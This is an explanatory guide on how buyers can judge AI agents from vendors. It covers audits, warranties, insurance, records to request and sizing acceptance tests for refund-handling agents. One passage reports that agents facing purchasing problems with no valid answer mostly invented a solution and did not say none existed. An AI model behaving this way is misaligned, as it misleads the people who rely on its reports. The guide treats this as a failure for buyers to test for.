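Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. The company has also started giving a METR team employee-like access. METR did its September assessment without payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator that depends on a company for access may still worry about losing it. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the field's independence and the science behind its tests.

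Outside audits will soon be more common. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, AI companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, which signed the accord, is working with the evaluator SecureBio and is in early discussions with several other organisations. Without shared standards for access and reporting, buyers may find it hard to compare results from different companies.

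Illinois has gone further and will require large developers of advanced AI to have outside audits from 2028. But making audits compulsory doesn't by itself stop a company from choosing a lenient auditor.

These audits apply to the companies that develop the most powerful models, and they focus on severe risks. They won't cover a small vendor that rents one of those models and connects it to a shop's payment system. The buyer can still reproduce part of the Gujarat system by choosing and paying the tester.

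### Warranties and insurance

A warranty can reveal quality without an auditor. Suppose a vendor charges $60,000 a year for an agent that handles 52,000 refunds, and each mistake costs the shop $50. If the agent fails in 0.2% of refunds, a promise to repay every loss would cost the vendor about $5,200 a year. If it fails in 3%, the same promise would cost $78,000, more than the vendor's fee. A vendor that knows its agent fails that often won't make the promise.

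Contract terms can make this signal useless. If the vendor caps its payments at $5,000 a year, the promise costs a careful vendor and a careless one about the same, and the careless one can easily afford it. The promise also means little if the vendor has no money to pay, or if it can refuse any claim by blaming the shop's settings.

Unnoticed mistakes are a bigger problem. If the shop notices only one wrong refund in ten, the careless vendor pays $7,800 instead of $78,000. The contract can solve this by basing the payment on the failure rate in a random sample. A clerk could check 1,000 refunds a year for $1,000. A 3% failure rate would produce about 30 mistakes in the sample, which implies roughly 1,560 among all the year's refunds. The vendor may suspect the shop of exaggerating, so the two should agree in advance on who settles disputed cases.

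Insurance can add a second opinion from a company with its own money at stake. The reinsurer Munich Re, for example, insures vendors that guarantee their AI's performance, and it examines the AI before setting a price. A general liability policy is much weaker evidence, because the insurer may never have looked at the agent. The policy also may not cover the agent's mistakes. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes claims arising from generative AI. The buyer should therefore read the exclusions and the coverage limit, and ask what the insurer tested.

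### Records and contract terms to ask for

The quality of today's agent and the quality of the vendor's testing are separate matters. A buyer can measure the first for itself with an acceptance test. The second matters because the vendor will keep changing the agent, and the buyer can't repeat a full test every week. Before paying for any tests, the buyer should ask for:

- The number of runs and failures in the latest tests, for each type of request, with the date and the exact model and product version.
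- An explanation of how the vendor scored the runs, and how often experts disagreed with the scoring.
- Complete records of about 30 test runs, including failures, which the buyer picks from a numbered list.
- Every change to the agent in the past year, and what the vendor retested after each one.
- Failures that reached customers in the past year, and how long the vendor took to notice and correct them.
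- Any outside reviews, with the reviewer's access, fee and freedom to publish.

The number of runs matters because a percentage alone can mislead. An agent advertised as 98% accurate may have passed 49 of 50 tests, which is consistent with a true rate from 89% to almost 100%. A vendor that reports no failures among hundreds of customers probably isn't looking for them. A vendor that can explain how it missed a failure, and which test it added afterwards, has given better evidence of careful work.

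These records describe the past, so the contract has to cover future changes. The buyer should ask for 30 days' notice before the vendor replaces the model, access to the old version until the buyer has tested the new one, and the right to leave without a penalty if the new version fails. The vendor may not be able to promise this for changes that its own supplier makes without notice. It can instead run the same 20 tasks every day and tell customers if the results suddenly get worse. At the earlier price of $1.84 a run, this would cost about $13,400 a year, or $134 for each of 100 customers.

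The contract should also require the vendor to report serious failures within a few days, including failures at other customers using the same version. A shop has no other way to learn that the agent paid false claims at a competitor last week. The shop should also have access to the records of the agent's runs on its own cases, because it can't investigate a wrong refund without them.

### Running an acceptance test

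An acceptance test should use the buyer's own work, in the product and with the settings the buyer would use. Past requests are the best source of test tasks. The buyer should keep them secret until the test, so the vendor can't prepare the agent for them, and should choose the passing score before seeing any results.

The written rules for a job often leave out what the staff consider obvious. One company told Lu and colleagues that it needed to convert clinical documents into another format. In meetings, the researchers learned that the work involved four steps of reasoning, including identifying the phases of a trial and checking the constraints on each form. They spent about a month with each company and usually revised the tasks three or four times. Refunds are simpler, but the shop should still ask its clerks to explain a few difficult decisions before it writes the scoring rules.

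The test should also include requests that have no good answer. When Lu and colleagues gave agents purchasing problems with conflicting requirements, the agents invented a solution in most responses instead of reporting that none existed. A shop could include a claim for an order that doesn't exist, or a claim on which two of its rules conflict, and check whether the agent asks a person for help.

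The size of the test depends on how small a difference the buyer needs to detect. To compare agents with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs per vendor is about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a false difference between two equally good agents to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For success rates of 90% and 95%, *n* is 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430. The table uses the earlier price of $21.84 a run, which includes expert scoring.

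| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per vendor | Cost per vendor |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 95% | 70 | $1,500 |
| 85% and 95% | 140 | $3,100 |
| 90% and 95% | 430 | $9,400 |
| 94% and 95% | 8,200 | $179,000 |

The 430 requests all have to be different, because repeated runs of the same request provide less evidence. A buyer that needs to show a failure rate below 1%, rather than choose between vendors, can use the rule of three instead.

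The refund firm handles 52,000 refunds a year, so raising accuracy from 90% to 95% would prevent 2,600 mistakes. At $50 each, those mistakes cost $130,000 a year, which justifies spending $18,800 to test both vendors. A shop with 2,000 refunds a year would avoid only 100 mistakes, worth $5,000, and would need almost four years to recover the cost of the test.

### What small buyers can do

A small shop can compare two vendors' agents with much less work by reading only the requests they handle differently, as described earlier for two versions of one agent. If both agents refund $90 on the same claim, both are right or both are wrong, so that claim doesn't help the shop choose between them.

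Suppose both agents are right on 88% of requests, only the better one is right on 7%, only the worse one is right on 2%, and both are wrong on 3%. Their success rates are then 95% and 90%, and about 280 shared requests are enough to detect the difference. Running both agents on these requests costs about $1,000 in fees. They would disagree on at most 34, which an expert could judge for $680. The test would cost about $1,700 in total instead of $18,800, and the shop would recover that cost in about four months.

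This method shows which agent is better but not whether either is good enough, so the expert should also check a few requests on which the agents agree. It also requires actions that are easy to compare, such as refunds. It doesn't suit letters to customers, because two letters will almost always differ.

If the shop is considering only one agent, it can test it on 50 past requests and reject it if it makes more than six mistakes. This test would reject an agent with an 80% success rate about nine times out of ten, and one with a 95% rate only about once in a hundred. It can't distinguish a 90% success rate from a 95% one, but it costs about $1,100, or a day or two of the owner's time.

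Shops with similar customers can also share a test. If five of them each supply 86 anonymised past requests, they have the 430 they need, and testing one vendor costs each shop about $1,900. A trade association could choose the tester and collect the money, so the tester wouldn't depend on the vendor for its fee. The shops should check that their refund rules are similar enough for the results to apply to all of them.

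When even this costs too much, a small buyer can limit its possible losses. It can start with a monthly contract, set a low daily limit in the payment system and have a clerk approve the agent's refunds. With a limit of $200 a day, an agent that went wrong on a Friday evening could pay out at most $800 by Monday morning, which is $200 for each day from Friday to Monday.
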